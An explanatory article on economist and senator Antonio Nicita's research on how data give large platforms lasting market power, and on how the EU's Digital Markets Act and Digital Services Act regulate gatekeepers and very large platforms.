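# Antonio Nicita on the Market Power of Digital Platforms, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act

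## Who is Antonio Nicita, and what do the two EU laws he writes about require?

Antonio Nicita (born 1968) is an Italian economist and politician who studies the regulation of markets and, since about 2018, especially of digital platforms. He has sat in the Italian Senate for the Democratic Party since October 2022. Before that he spent six years on the board of AGCOM, Italy's communications and media regulator. His writing on platforms, much of it co-authored, covers the market power that large firms gain from data and how news and opinion circulate on their services. The European Union passed laws on both subjects in 2022. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for how the most powerful platforms treat businesses and consumers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what online services must do about illegal content and what the largest must also do about wider risks to society.

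### From competition cases to the Senate

Nicita studied at Bocconi University in Milan and took a doctorate at Siena with a thesis on incomplete contracts, which do not provide for everything that may happen between the parties. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), he then worked on mergers and abuses of dominance at the Italian competition authority from July 1997 to March 2000. One of these abuses was the margin squeeze, in which a firm sells an input to its competitors at a price that leaves them no room to match its retail offer. His early academic work, many years before he wrote about data, dealt with a related problem. In 2001, and again in 2007 with a co-author, he published on essential facilities, which are inputs that rivals need in order to compete but cannot reproduce, so the law may require the owner to share them.

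From 2003 to June 2014 he was also a senior partner at Studio Economico, a consultancy that advised companies in antitrust and regulatory proceedings. The main clients he names include Telecom Italia, Vodafone, Fastweb, Sky, Qualcomm and the Italian banking association. None of the main clients he names is a search engine, social network or online marketplace. But several had reason to care how regulators treat such firms, since messaging apps replace the calls and texts that telephone companies sell, and online video competes with Sky for viewers. A sceptical reader may want to bear this possible interest in mind, though the consultancy ended about four years before the first of his works on platforms.

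He also worked in government in 2007 and 2008, in the office of the prime minister, Romano Prodi, and on the technical staff of the telecommunications minister, Paolo Gentiloni. In November 2014 he became a commissioner at AGCOM, where he says his work covered access to telecoms networks, online advertising, big data, disinformation and hate speech. AGCOM decides as a board, so its findings from those years can't be read as his personal opinions. But his post there matters when reading his own work, because in 2019, while still a commissioner, he published an essay titled "Has the Time Come for a Digital Regulatory Authority?", and AGCOM had an obvious stake in that question.

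Nicita has been a full professor of economic policy at LUMSA, a university in Rome, since February 2019. In November 2021 he joined the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an independent body inside the European Commission that checks the quality of the Commission's draft impact assessments early in the legislative process. The Commission had proposed both the DMA and the DSA eleven months earlier, in December 2020, so his membership of the Board does not suggest that he helped review either proposal.

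### The economics of a free search engine

A platform is a firm that connects groups of users and sets the terms on which they interact. A search engine funded by advertising, for example, serves people who are searching and businesses that want to reach them, and its owner decides what each group sees and pays. Economists call this a two-sided market, or a multi-sided market if it serves more groups, such as the publishers whose pages appear in the results.

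Such services usually have strong network effects, meaning that the service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. On a telephone network the effect is direct, because every new subscriber is one more person to call. In search it is less direct. More searchers make the engine more attractive to advertisers. Their searches also produce data on which results people open and which they ignore, and the owner can use that data to improve the ranking for later searches. Extra advertisers do little for searchers except pay for the service.

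This asymmetry explains why the searcher pays nothing. In an invented example, the engine has one million users, and advertisers pay 40 euros a year to reach each of them. If searching is free, the owner earns 40 million euros a year. If the owner charges users 5 euros a year and a fifth of them leave, the remaining 800,000 bring in 45 euros each, or 36 million. The fee loses the owner 4 million euros, and the engine also loses searches that would have helped improve its results. The sensible price for users may therefore be zero, or even less than zero if free extras such as e-mail or maps bring in enough people.

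People who use a free search engine still give it their attention and data in exchange. But competition economists often begin a test for market power by asking whether customers would leave after a price rise of 5 or 10 per cent, and this doesn't work when the price is zero, because a percentage increase leaves it at zero. Any harm to users has to come as worse results, more advertising or less privacy, all of which are harder to measure than a price.

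The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lists features that make such markets hard to enter, and most of them fit the example. Adding one more user costs almost nothing. People tend to use one service for a given purpose instead of several side by side (economists call using several "multi-homing"). The owner can carry data from one line of business into another. None of this is unlawful, and some of it is good for users, since a search engine improves by learning from its searches. The legislators worried that the combination can protect the established firm from newcomers, however innovative and efficient they are, and that businesses that depend on that firm then have to accept whatever terms it sets. Nicita co-wrote two papers, published in 2020 and 2023, on why data in particular should make such a position last.

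### Antitrust and rules set in advance

EU antitrust law rests on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 forbids agreements that restrict competition, and Article 102 forbids a dominant firm from abusing its position. If the owner of a search engine also runs a price-comparison site and places it above rival sites in the results, an authority acting under Article 102 has to define a market, show that the firm dominates it and establish that the placement is an abuse. The firm may argue that the practice is efficient or is otherwise objectively justified. The authority can order a change only after all this, and its order applies to that firm and that conduct.

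Under ex ante regulation, the legislator sets out in advance what certain firms must and must not do. The enforcer then has to show that the rules cover the firm and that the firm broke one of them. Under the DMA, for instance, a regulated search engine may not rank its owner's services above those of third parties. *La Legge sui Mercati Digitali dell'UE e la Legge sui Servizi Digitali* (2023), a European Parliament guide for the public, lists such ranking among unfair practices.

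European Union legislators said they added fixed rules to antitrust enforcement because enforcement comes after the event, requires long investigation of complicated facts one case at a time, and reaches only some kinds of market power. A platform can be an unavoidable route to customers without being dominant in the legal sense. However, an antitrust authority that looks at effects can leave harmless or useful conduct alone, whereas a fixed rule applies to it as well as to harmful conduct.

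The two methods have coexisted for decades in telecommunications, where Nicita spent much of his career. A regulator sets the terms of access to networks beforehand, and a competition authority pursues abuses afterwards. The DMA likewise leaves Articles 101 and 102 in force. Its stated aim differs from theirs, so a gatekeeper's duties do not depend on proof that its conduct has damaged competition in a particular market.

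### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) aims to ensure "contestable and fair markets in the digital sector" (Article 1). A market is contestable if a rival has a realistic chance of entering and winning users. Fairness concerns the terms a platform imposes on businesses and consumers who have little bargaining power against it.

The rules apply only to gatekeepers, firms that the Commission has designated because one of their services is an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The service must belong to one of ten categories of "core platform service", such as search engines, social networks, operating systems, cloud computing and online advertising. The firm must also meet three requirements, and it is presumed to meet each one if it passes a numerical test.

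| Requirement | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same core platform service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year |
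| Entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user numbers reached in each of the last three financial years |

A firm that reaches all the thresholds may argue that, exceptionally, it still does not meet the three requirements. The Commission can also designate a firm that falls short of a threshold if a market investigation shows that it meets the requirements. The factors the Commission may then consider include network effects, lock-in and "data driven advantages", so the economics of the search engine is directly relevant to the legal decision. A gatekeeper has six months to comply once the Commission has listed the service in question.

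The Commission is the sole enforcer. National competition authorities may investigate a suspected breach on their own territory if national law allows it, but they must stop once the Commission opens proceedings. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the main obligations. The maximum rises to 20 per cent if the firm commits the same or a similar infringement, in the same service, within eight years of an earlier decision against it. For failures such as withholding information, the maximum is 1 per cent.

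The Digital Markets Act entered into force on 1 November 2022 and has applied since 2 May 2023. According to wired-gov's notice *Digital Markets Act* (2022), the Parliament and the Council agreed on the law in record time, in March 2022, about fifteen months after it was proposed.

### The Digital Services Act

The DSA covers far more firms than the DMA and imposes different duties. These duties are cumulative, according to the European Parliament's summary of the final act, *Digital Services Act* (2022). Every intermediary service, including basic internet access providers, must state in its terms the grounds on which it restricts what users do. Hosting services, which store material for their users, must also give people a way to report illegal content. Online platforms have further duties, such as those on advertising and on explaining how they recommend content, and marketplaces must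 be able to trace their traders. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from some of these obligations.

The DSA places its heaviest obligations on very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that their services create, including risks to elections and media pluralism. In the text that the Council of the European Union released before publication, the figure represents about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission is to adjust it if that population grows or shrinks by 5 per cent or more. The DMA uses the same number of users, but the DSA threshold includes no test of turnover, market value or business customers, so a non-commercial service with a large enough audience can be a very large online platform without being a gatekeeper.

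The DSA's enforcement is more complicated than the DMA's. Each member state names a Digital Services Coordinator, and a company is generally supervised by the country where it has its main EU establishment. Only the Commission can enforce the heaviest set of duties on very large platforms. It can also enforce the rest of the law against them, and the home country may do so only if the Commission has not opened proceedings for the same infringement. National law must set the maximum fine for breaching an obligation at 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

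Italy's coordinator is AGCOM, Nicita's former authority. The government gave it the role in a decree-law of September 2023 that mostly concerned youth hardship and juvenile crime (Di Giorgi, 2023, *AGCOM appointed as Italian Digital Services Coordinator*). AGCOM can fine companies under its jurisdiction up to that 6 per cent, but it has limited power over the best-known platforms because Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland. If an Italian user complains about one of them, AGCOM can pass the complaint on or ask its Irish counterpart to investigate. The Irish regulator then has two months to reply, though it may first ask for more information.

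The DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022 and has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Very large platforms had to comply earlier, starting four months after the Commission notified them of their designation. The Commission made the first designations on 25 April 2023.

### His works on platforms and his bills

Nicita's main publications on the subject are these:

- **2018:** "Platform Capitalism", an article in the journal *Intermedia*.
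- **2019:** *Big Data*, a book with Marco Delmastro on how data are changing the world, and an essay on freedom of expression and pluralism online.
- **2020:** an article with Alain Marciano and Giovanni Ramello on the law and economics of big data.
- **2021:** *Il mercato delle verità* ("The market of truths"), a book on disinformation as a threat to democracy.
- **2022:** *Regulating Digital Markets*, a book with Antonio Manganelli on the European approach.
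- **2023:** a paper with Victor Glass and Stefano Gori on the advantage of seeing market data before rivals do, which he had listed as submitted in 2021.

As a senator, Nicita has limited room to legislate on market power, because the DMA forbids member states to place further obligations on gatekeepers for the purpose of keeping markets contestable and fair. His first bill on digital policy is about procedure. The Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni in materia di legge annuale per il digitale* (2023) lists him as first signatory of a proposal for a yearly law on digital matters. A committee of seven regulators and agencies, including AGCOM and the competition authority, would report every September on obstacles to digital development. The government would have sixty days to put a bill before parliament and would have to list the regulators' recommendations it did not intend to follow.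 Nicita's bill went to a parliamentary committee in November 2023, and the committee had not begun to examine it by 7 December 2025.

Two later proposals concern what people see online. *Disposizioni in materia di contrasto alle espressioni d'odio e alla diffamazione* (Nicita, Boccia and colleagues, 2025) would make defaming a group through hate speech a civil wrong, with damages, and leave criminal law unchanged. In April 2026, senators presented a bill against social media addiction that would require platforms to stop profiling users by default and to be more open about how their algorithms choose content (Reuters, 2026). Nicita signed it with his party colleague Lorenzo Basso. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Social media, bill to ban algorithm addiction*, it would also make the top managers of large platforms and AI systems more accountable, within existing European rules. The DSA already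 requires very large platforms to offer a way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling, and the bill would make this the default.

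## Why does he think data give large platforms lasting market power?

Nicita has given two overlapping answers. Marciano, Nicita and Ramello (2020), in *Big data and big techs*, argue that platforms gain power by keeping private the information that a competitive market would make public. Glass, Nicita and Gori (2023), in *Online Platform Dominance*, argue that a large platform's advantage comes from seeing what is happening in a market before its rivals do. The two accounts call for somewhat different remedies, and evidence for one does not always support the other.

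### Private information and the informational aftermarket

The starting point is Friedrich Hayek's argument, in a 1945 essay, that competitive markets spread knowledge through prices. Nobody knows what every buyer wants or what every seller can supply, but people act on the little they do know, and their purchases move prices that everyone can see. If frost destroys part of the coffee crop, the price rises, and people drink less coffee without ever hearing about the frost. Competition turns scattered private knowledge into public information that nobody can charge for.

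A platform gathers scattered knowledge too, but has no reason to publish it. The owner of an online marketplace can record what people searched for, what they looked at without buying and which price they finally accepted. Outsiders see little more than the price. The owner can use the rest to match buyers with sellers, often very well, and to earn an informational rent, which is a profit from knowing something others do not.

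Marciano and colleagues then argue that, because the information stays inside the platform, its owner can make good matches only among the people and products it observes. They conclude that to be as efficient as a competitive market, the platform would have to observe the whole market, so all the trade would have to pass through it. They see this as the data economy's dilemma between "decentralization" and "concentration".

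That conclusion holds only if extra data remains valuable to a platform that already has a lot of it. If a platform that sees 40 per cent of trades can match people nearly as well as one that sees them all, two platforms of that size could compete with each other. Economists disagree about how quickly the value of extra data falls.

In antitrust, an aftermarket is a market that buyers enter because of an earlier purchase. Someone choosing a printer can compare many brands, but afterwards needs cartridges that fit the one they bought. Marciano and colleagues describe an informational aftermarket, in which one platform has profiled a user so well that the user stops comparing alternatives. The user is free to go elsewhere, but another service would have no data about them and would at first give worse recommendations, so looking around seems a waste of time. The platform could then recommend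 things that are good enough for the user and more profitable for itself, and the user would not notice because they would have nothing to compare them with.

The authors concede that rivals can often replace a platform's data with data from other sources, and that newcomers have displaced dominant digital firms before. Both points weaken the claim that power based on data must last. They weaken the idea of the aftermarket less, because a rival may be able to buy plenty of data about people in general and still lack a particular user's history.

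The same reasoning supports data portability, a user's right to take their personal data from one service to another. If the profile keeps people from comparing services, a user who can take it to a competitor should get decent recommendations there from the first day. But this remedy depends on users knowing about the right and wanting to use it.

### What the Italian authorities found

To support the claim that people exchange their data for free services, Marciano and colleagues cite work from AGCOM, where Nicita was a commissioner at the time. In 2017 AGCOM had opened a joint inquiry into big data with the competition authority (AGCM) and the data protection authority. For AGCOM's interim report, *Big data* (2018), AGCOM economists and engineers at Sapienza University in Rome collected information on 1,135,700 apps from Google Play, the main app store for Android phones. The sample covered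 about 80 per cent of the store and left out apps that few people had downloaded. Delmastro, Nicita's co-author on the book *Big Data*, dates the apps to 2015 in slides.

The researchers recorded each app's price, downloads, ratings and required permissions, such as access to the phone's location or stored files. Free apps required 6.4 permissions on average and paid apps 3.8. The gap remained when AGCOM counted only permissions that expose sensitive data. Under the narrowest of its three definitions of such permissions, the averages were 1.1 and 0.6. In a press release from AGCOM (2018), Nicita said the study had confirmed that data have an implicit price. He added that it would be interesting to see whether the GDPR, the EU data protection regulation that had just come into effect, would change that price.

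The term "implicit price" slightly overstates the result. In the sample, 86 per cent of the apps were free, and the model that AGCOM estimated predicts only whether an app is free or paid, not how much a paid app costs. Apps that requested the user's location or full internet access were less likely to charge, while those that requested the phone's identity were slightly more likely to. Permissions to read text messages or profile information were not significantly associated with charging. Part of the gap between free and paid apps may arise because free apps that show adverts need internet access to fetch them, whether or not anyone values the user's data.

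AGCOM was more convincing when it described what is unusual about exchanging data for apps. The user hands over data once to get an app, and the developer may keep using the data for purposes that neither of them had in mind. No contract sets a price for these later uses. AGCOM concluded that firms collect more data than is best for society.

But the developer of a torch app can exchange services for data just as Google does, so the exchange alone is not evidence of lasting power. The interim report's download figures are more relevant. About 98 per cent of the apps had fewer than 100,000 downloads, while only six apps in the world had passed a billion installations, five of them Google's and one Facebook's. Google's data may have helped its apps reach that scale, but it may also have helped that phone makers install many of them before the phones are sold.

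Marciano and colleagues also cite a survey in which 60 per cent of users knew that they were exchanging their data. The figure probably comes from the competition authority's part of the inquiry, AGCM's *Indagine conoscitiva sui Big Data*, for which 2,269 people answered an online questionnaire in late February 2018. Of these, 61.5 per cent knew that their activity online produces data that can be used to analyse and predict their behaviour. When asked separately whether consenting to the use of one's data is a condition of getting services free, only 39 per cent said yes, while 20 per cent said no and 41 per cent did not know. If this is the right survey, most respondents knew that they were producing data, but only a minority knew that they were exchanging it for services. That arguably helps the theory, since people who don't realise they are making an exchange are unlikely to look for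 better terms.

The answers on portability were less encouraging. Only 9 per cent knew that they would be able to get a copy of their data and move it to another service, although the GDPR did not give them that right until three months after the survey. AGCM also found that 54 per cent would like a copy. Of the rest, 41 per cent said they did not want to transfer their data to another platform, which was the most common reason given. The survey does not show whether these people were caught in an informational aftermarket or simply liked the service they had.

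AGCM expected to finish its work by the end of 2018, according to its June 2018 press release, *Fact-finding Survey on Big Data*, but the three authorities published joint recommendations in July 2019 and a final report in February 2020. They asked for easier portability between platforms through open and interoperable standards, reform of merger control and permanent coordination among themselves.

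### The advantage of seeing data first

Glass and colleagues accept several points that critics of the large platforms usually dispute. They agree that each additional batch of data tends to add less than the one before, that much of it goes out of date quickly, and that rivals can collect similar data from people who use several services. They also accept that rivals can buy data from brokers, often cheaply, partly because people resemble each other. If others like you have already given away their data, a firm can guess a lot about you, so your own data are worth less. For these reasons, the authors do not regard data as an essential facility.

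The remaining advantage is that a large platform sees detailed data on its own market before anyone else can. It has each figure to itself only briefly, but new figures arrive constantly, so it is always ahead. Glass and colleagues call this a first-viewer advantage and think it would survive even if the platform had to publish everything after a fixed delay.

They expect the platform to forecast better in three ways. It makes smaller errors when it predicts total demand for a class of products, so it can plan its resources better. Because it sees many products, it can pick out one that is growing unusually fast, perhaps before the maker knows how unusual that is. And because it sees many classes of product, it notices structural breaks (lasting changes in what people buy) sooner. For example, a drop in suitcase sales could just be a bad week, but if sales of sun cream and travel plugs drop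 as well, people have probably stopped travelling.

The paper has no numerical model, but an invented example shows how a temporary lead can give a permanent edge. Suppose daily demand follows a random walk, so each day's figure is the previous day's plus an independent random shock with a standard deviation of 10 units. The best forecast for tomorrow is the latest known figure. A platform that knows today's figure misses only tomorrow's shock, so its typical error is 10. A rival whose data are three days older misses four shocks. Their variances add up, so its typical error is the square root of 4 × 100, which is 20. The rival eventually gets every figure and may have ten years of past data, yet its typical error stays twice the platform's. Cutting the delay from three days to one would reduce the rival's error to about 14.

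All this depends on shocks that last. If demand only fluctuates around a fixed average that both firms know, and today's fluctuation has no bearing on tomorrow's, both will forecast the average and both will be wrong by 10. The advantage disappears. In between, its size depends on how much of today's departure from the average carries over to tomorrow:

| Share carried over to the next day | Platform's typical error | Rival's typical error |
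|---|---|---|
| All of it (random walk) | 10 | 20 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 17.3 |
| 50 per cent | 10 | 11.5 |
| None | 10 | 10 |

So seeing data first should be worth a lot for new gadgets or a social network that is catching on. It should be worth very little for toothpaste until the average shifts, when the platform would learn of the change three days early. Glass and colleagues also expect the advantage to be largest in new markets with a lot of innovation, and where the platform runs its own market, as Google does with its advertising auctions.

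A better forecast is also useless unless the firm can act on it in time. A three-day lead may be enough to move stock between warehouses, but not to buy a company, which takes months. Glass and colleagues recognise that an acquisition requires a lead long enough for the platform to understand the company's prospects better than its owners do. Whether platforms often have such a lead is an empirical question.

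The example also shows a weakness in data portability as a remedy. Users who download their data and take them to a rival give it a record of their past activity, which helps it make recommendations and so compete in the informational aftermarket. But if they still shop on the old platform, that platform still gets the first look at their next purchase. The rival would need a continuous feed of data to overcome that advantage.

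### The comparison with insider trading

Glass and colleagues compare the platform to a trader who buys shares using information that the market does not yet have. Suppose a small firm sells a new product through a marketplace. The marketplace's owner can see that the product is doing far better than similar ones did at the same stage, while the small firm knows only its own sales. The owner could then offer to buy the firm for less than it is worth, or copy the product. In either case, the small firm has taken the risk of innovating and the platform collects much of the return. If start-ups expect this, they may innovate less, or wait until they have the money and experience to bargain on more equal terms.

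Economists and lawyers have long disagreed about whether insider trading makes markets less efficient, and Glass and colleagues say the same doubt applies to platforms. A platform that acts early on good information may invest in a promising product sooner. It may also lower the cost of trading enough to leave society better off, even if it charges too much.

The comparison is weaker on fairness. In American law, trading on private information is generally illegal only if the trader breaches a duty to someone, such as the company's shareholders. A platform that studies its own sales records looks more like an investor who has done some research. Calling its conduct unfair requires explaining what it owes the businesses whose sales it is watching, and the paper does not really do this.

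Facebook's purchase of Instagram shows how hard it would be to prove the harm. Facebook paid $1 billion for a firm with thirteen employees. Whether that was too little depends on what Instagram would have become without Facebook's money and engineers. Glass and colleagues suggest finding out what each side knew at the time, starting with interviews of the thirteen employees. They then suggest examining all of Facebook's acquisitions, including the failures.

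### Does the evidence support it?

The best-known objection comes from Hal Varian, who was Google's chief economist and so had an obvious stake in the matter. As Glass and colleagues report it, he argues from sampling theory that halving the error of an estimate from a random sample takes four times as much data, so beyond a certain size more data hardly help. This is a serious problem for the idea that a platform must become the whole market. The objection doesn't seem to apply to the first-viewer advantage, because more data from last week won't show what happened today.

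If a small sample is nearly as good as a large one, a rival needs only a small sample of fresh data. Credit card companies see purchases as they happen, and mobile operators see where people are, so either might forecast total demand almost as well as Amazon or Google. But they would struggle to spot a single rising product, because something that sells 200 units a day would appear only about twice a day in a 1 per cent sample. Of the three forecasting gains, spotting rising products early therefore looks hardest for rivals to match, and it also matters most for the comparison with insider trading.

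Glass and colleagues include a similar idea in their test of market power. They ask whether a dataset is important to competition and whether rivals are unable to reproduce it in real time. This is a narrower form of the essential facility question, applied to the live feed instead of the stored data. They don't say which feeds would qualify, but they suggest excluding data gathered through cloud computing, because even Amazon, the largest provider, has only about 30 per cent of that market.

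Varian also argued that processing data is no longer a barrier to entry because any firm can now rent computing power and machine-learning software, and Glass and colleagues largely agree. Nuccio and Guerzoni (2019) disagree in *Big data hell or heaven?*. They trace concentration to network effects and to the high fixed costs of analysing data, including servers, software and skilled staff, and they note that Google's capital spending reached $10.9 billion in 2016. On their account, a few firms would come to dominate even if everyone saw the data at the same moment. The long dominance of large platforms therefore fits several theories and can't by itself confirm Nicita's. Nuccio and Guerzoni add that concentration alone does not make society worse off, especially if the dominant firm spends its profits on better products.

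Some large platforms have failed or lost ground where data should have helped them. Google probably had data similar to Facebook's from its advertising business, yet its social network, Google+, failed. Facebook's position as the first viewer of friendships and conversations could explain that failure, but network effects explain it at least as well. TikTok's success is harder for the theory to explain. Facebook had the first view of how people used social media, yet TikTok won a huge audience with a new approach. Glass and colleagues treat TikTok as evidence that innovation can overcome the benefits of size, although its owner, ByteDance, already ran large news and video apps in China. Google's Chrome likewise overtook Microsoft's Internet Explorer, although Microsoft must have had the better view of how people used browsers. These cases don't refute the theory, since it claims only that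 data give an advantage, but they suggest that this advantage is often smaller than that of a good new idea.

The most relevant statistics concern Amazon, which sells its own goods alongside those of other firms and can see how well they all sell. Zhu and Liu, whose study Glass and colleagues discuss, used more than 163,000 observations and found that Amazon entered 3 per cent of the product spaces they examined over ten months. It preferred products with higher sales and better reviews, and avoided those that took sellers more effort to grow, roughly as the theory predicts. But Amazon's reviews and best-seller lists are public, so a rival retailer might have picked many of the same products. The models also explained very little of the variation, with a pseudo R-squared of 3 to 5 per cent, and Glass and colleagues call the results suggestive at best.

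*Online Platform Dominance* proposes a way to measure the advantage a platform gets from seeing data first, but makes no estimates itself. Glass and colleagues suggest that investigators identify a platform's main source of revenue, find the data behind it, measure how quickly those data reach people inside and outside the firm, and then work out what the head start is worth. For Amazon, they suggest two signs of this first-viewer advantage. Its own-brand goods might take a growing share of sales on the site, or the companies it buys might grow faster than others that sell there. Either could also happen because Amazon gives its own products a better place on the page. The available figures count against the first sign, since a chart by Hazlett that Glass and colleagues cite shows other sellers' share of sales on Amazon rising.

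## What does he say antitrust cannot do, and how far does the Digital Markets Act fill the gap?

Marciano, Nicita and Ramello's 2020 paper gives four reasons why antitrust alone cannot deal with large platforms. Cases take too long. When a service is free, it is hard to say which market it belongs to or to show harm to consumers. Authorities have allowed important mergers. And regulators know less about a platform than its owner does. Nicita and his co-authors still think antitrust cases are useful because they can outline the rules that legislation then codifies.

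### What antitrust misses

The Commission's case about Google's price-comparison service shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commission opened it in November 2010, fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017 and won the final appeal in September 2024. If a platform's advantage renews itself every day, as Nicita argues, a rival may not survive a case that lasts fourteen years.

Part of the delay comes from having to define a market. Glass and colleagues take up an argument by the scholars Nicolas Petit and David Teece that the usual tests are designed to detect a firm that restricts output and raises prices in an existing market, whereas platforms compete to capture new ones. It is also unclear who competes with whom. Google's biggest competitor in search is arguably Amazon's search box. If the market is general web search, Google has hardly any competition, but if it includes product searches,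 Amazon is a serious rival.

Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp illustrates both the merger problem and the information problem. Facebook told the Commission in 2014 that it could not reliably match the accounts of people who used both services, and the Commission cleared the deal. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it would link users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles. The Commission concluded that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that this was possible. It fined the company €110 million for giving misleading information, but the merger stood.

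Michalis, who writes on communications policy, blames these failures on a narrow reading of competition law, focused on consumer welfare, that prevailed from about the mid-1970s to the mid-2010s, rather than on limits inherent in antitrust. On that account, authorities could have used existing laws to stop more of the largest platforms' growth. This is a good answer to the complaint about mergers, but a broader reading of the law would not make cases faster or give the Commission the knowledge that Facebook's engineers had.

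### From cases to rules

The DMA looks a lot like the process that Marciano and colleagues recommend. Unioncamere (2023), the association of Italian chambers of commerce, traces the law to twenty years of cases against Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Amazon. It says these cases produced principles tested well enough to codify. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Digital Markets Regulation Handbook* likewise links the DMA's rules on app-store billing to investigations of Apple, and its rules on the use of business customers' data to investigations of Amazon and Meta.

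"Tested" is too strong for at least one of these rules. The Commission formally accused Amazon of misusing its sellers' data in November 2020 and proposed a general ban on the practice the next month. The Amazon case ended two years later with promises from the company and no finding that it had broken the law. So legislators turned the accusation into a rule before any court had examined it. This may be unavoidable if the point is to act quickly, but it means that legislators took ideas for rules from the cases more than proof that the rules were right.

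Marciano and colleagues also warn against reducing regulation to the principles of competition law, and give two examples from telecoms. The first is call termination, which means delivering a call to the person being called. Only that person's network can do this, so even the smallest operator has a monopoly over calls to its customers. Competing for customers gives it no reason to lower what it charges other networks for those calls, so regulators had to cap the charge. The second is roaming. Several French operators might compete for French customers, but an Italian on holiday in France had chosen an operator in Italy, probably without comparing roaming prices. EU legislators capped those prices from 2007 and abolished most surcharges for travellers in 2017.

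The DMA partly addresses this warning. It does not require the Commission to prove dominance, and one of its two aims is fairness. De Streel (2026), in *EU Big Tech Laws*, considers whether the DMA and DSA amount to a form of public utilities regulation, the tradition from which the telecoms examples come. *Regulating Digital Markets* (Manganelli and Nicita, 2022) makes a similar connection. Its chapter on economic power examines how competition law and regulation can complement each other, and calls the proposed DMA a step "Toward a Ne[x]t Neutrality", a pun on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Applied to platforms, the principle suggests that the owner of a marketplace or search engine should treat all the businesses that depend on it alike, including its own.

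The book appeared in March 2022, before the law's text was final, and the authors considered European digital policy not yet complete or effective. An earlier chapter describes competition "for (being) the market", the 2020 paper's idea of a platform so large that trade has to pass through it. This idea explains why a duty of neutrality might be needed even if the platform won its position fairly.

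### Who should enforce the rules?

At a conference in Naples in January 2019, Nicita proposed merging AGCOM and Italy's data protection authority, as equals, into a single digital regulator, while keeping antitrust separate. According to AGCOM's *Nicita, “È tempo per un’authority unica di regolazione per il digitale* (2019), he argued that the two bodies' work increasingly overlapped as data became the main product of communications businesses, and that separate authorities might pursue conflicting aims. He also expected a merged authority to have more bargaining power with global platforms. He said algorithms were already a form of private regulation, and asked whether public regulation should now prevent lasting dominance, protect pluralism and give users full ownership of their data.

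Nicita's *Has the Time Come for a Digital Regulatory Authority?* (December 2019) starts from the related observation that telecoms and media regulation developed around a division between physical networks and the services that run on them, and that digital platforms have crossed this division.

The DMA addresses bargaining power differently, by making the Commission the enforcer. This seems better, because even a large Italian authority would still have faced companies whose European headquarters are mostly elsewhere. The DMA does less to reconcile conflicting aims. Data protection authorities still enforce the GDPR separately, and the DMA only brings them together with other regulators in an advisory group. In October 2025, more than a year after gatekeepers first had to comply with both laws, the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which represents those authorities, published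 draft guidelines on how the two fit together.

Marciano and colleagues see a tension between privacy rules and access to data, since rivals may need data to compete but the people it describes may not want it shared. A platform can also use privacy against its competitors. In April 2021 Apple began making apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, which Glass and colleagues cite as a possible case of one platform harming another. The Italian competition authority fined Apple €98.6 million over the policy in December 2025. It found that Apple's terms forced developers to ask users twice for the same consent, but did not object to protecting privacy. The authority's ability to make this fine distinction is a point in favour of antitrust, though it took four and a half years.

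### Three recommendations beside the DMA

Glass and colleagues make three recommendations for reducing the advantage of seeing market data first:

1. When a platform wants to buy a company, regulators should make it show the company what it paid for earlier acquisitions and what they are worth now, in a form the company can verify.
2. The platform should give the company enough information to tell whether it is doing unusually well compared with similar firms.
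3. A regulator could collect aggregate data in real time and publish them, or require platforms to sell categories of aggregate data that do not reveal their internal operations.

They want other firms to have access to the same information, but do not call for breaking up platforms. They also suggest that the US Department of Justice could review acquisitions of small companies.

The DMA contains six rules on the same subjects:

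| Subject | What a gatekeeper must do |
|---|---|
| Combining personal data | Not combine a user's data from different services unless the user has a real choice and consents |
| Business users' data | Not use non-public data from its business users, or from their customers, to compete with them |
| Self-preferencing | Not rank its own products above similar ones from other firms |
| Access for business users | Give them free, continuous, real-time access to data from their own activity and their customers' |
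| Search data | Let rival search engines have data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, on fair terms and with personal data anonymised |
| Acquisitions | Tell the Commission in advance about any planned purchase of a digital business, however small |

The 2023 paper still calls the DMA a proposal, although the law had begun to apply before the paper came out. It describes most of these rules but leaves out the one on acquisitions, which is closest to the paper's first recommendation. It also presents the ban on combining data as absolute and mentions consent only for signing users in to other services.

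Under American insider trading law, a company insider who knows something important must either make it public or not trade. Glass and colleagues mostly choose the equivalent of disclosure for platforms, while the DMA's rule on business users' data resembles the ban on trading. A platform may keep the data to itself but may not use them to compete with the firms they came from. This directly addresses a marketplace that spots a successful product and copies it. It is much less clear that the rule covers a marketplace that buys the product's maker instead, since buying a company is not obviously competing with it. The rule is also hard to enforce, because an employee who has seen the figures can always say that the idea came from somewhere else.

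Glass and colleagues want the target of an acquisition to know about the buyer's earlier bargains, but under the DMA it learns nothing about them. Instead, the Commission learns the value of the deal and passes the information to national competition authorities. The Commission's ability to act also shrank in September 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the biotechnology firm Illumina, that national authorities can't refer a merger to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. Italy has had the power to review some small deals since 2022, but many member states have not.

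The purchase history may also be of little help to a seller. Suppose a platform has bought ten start-ups for €20 million each, and one is now worth €1 billion while the rest are worth nothing. The average is €100 million, so the platform has done very well. But an eleventh start-up would not know whether it resembles the success or the nine failures. Glass and colleagues also recognise that more expensive acquisitions might keep promising firms from getting a large platform's help to grow.

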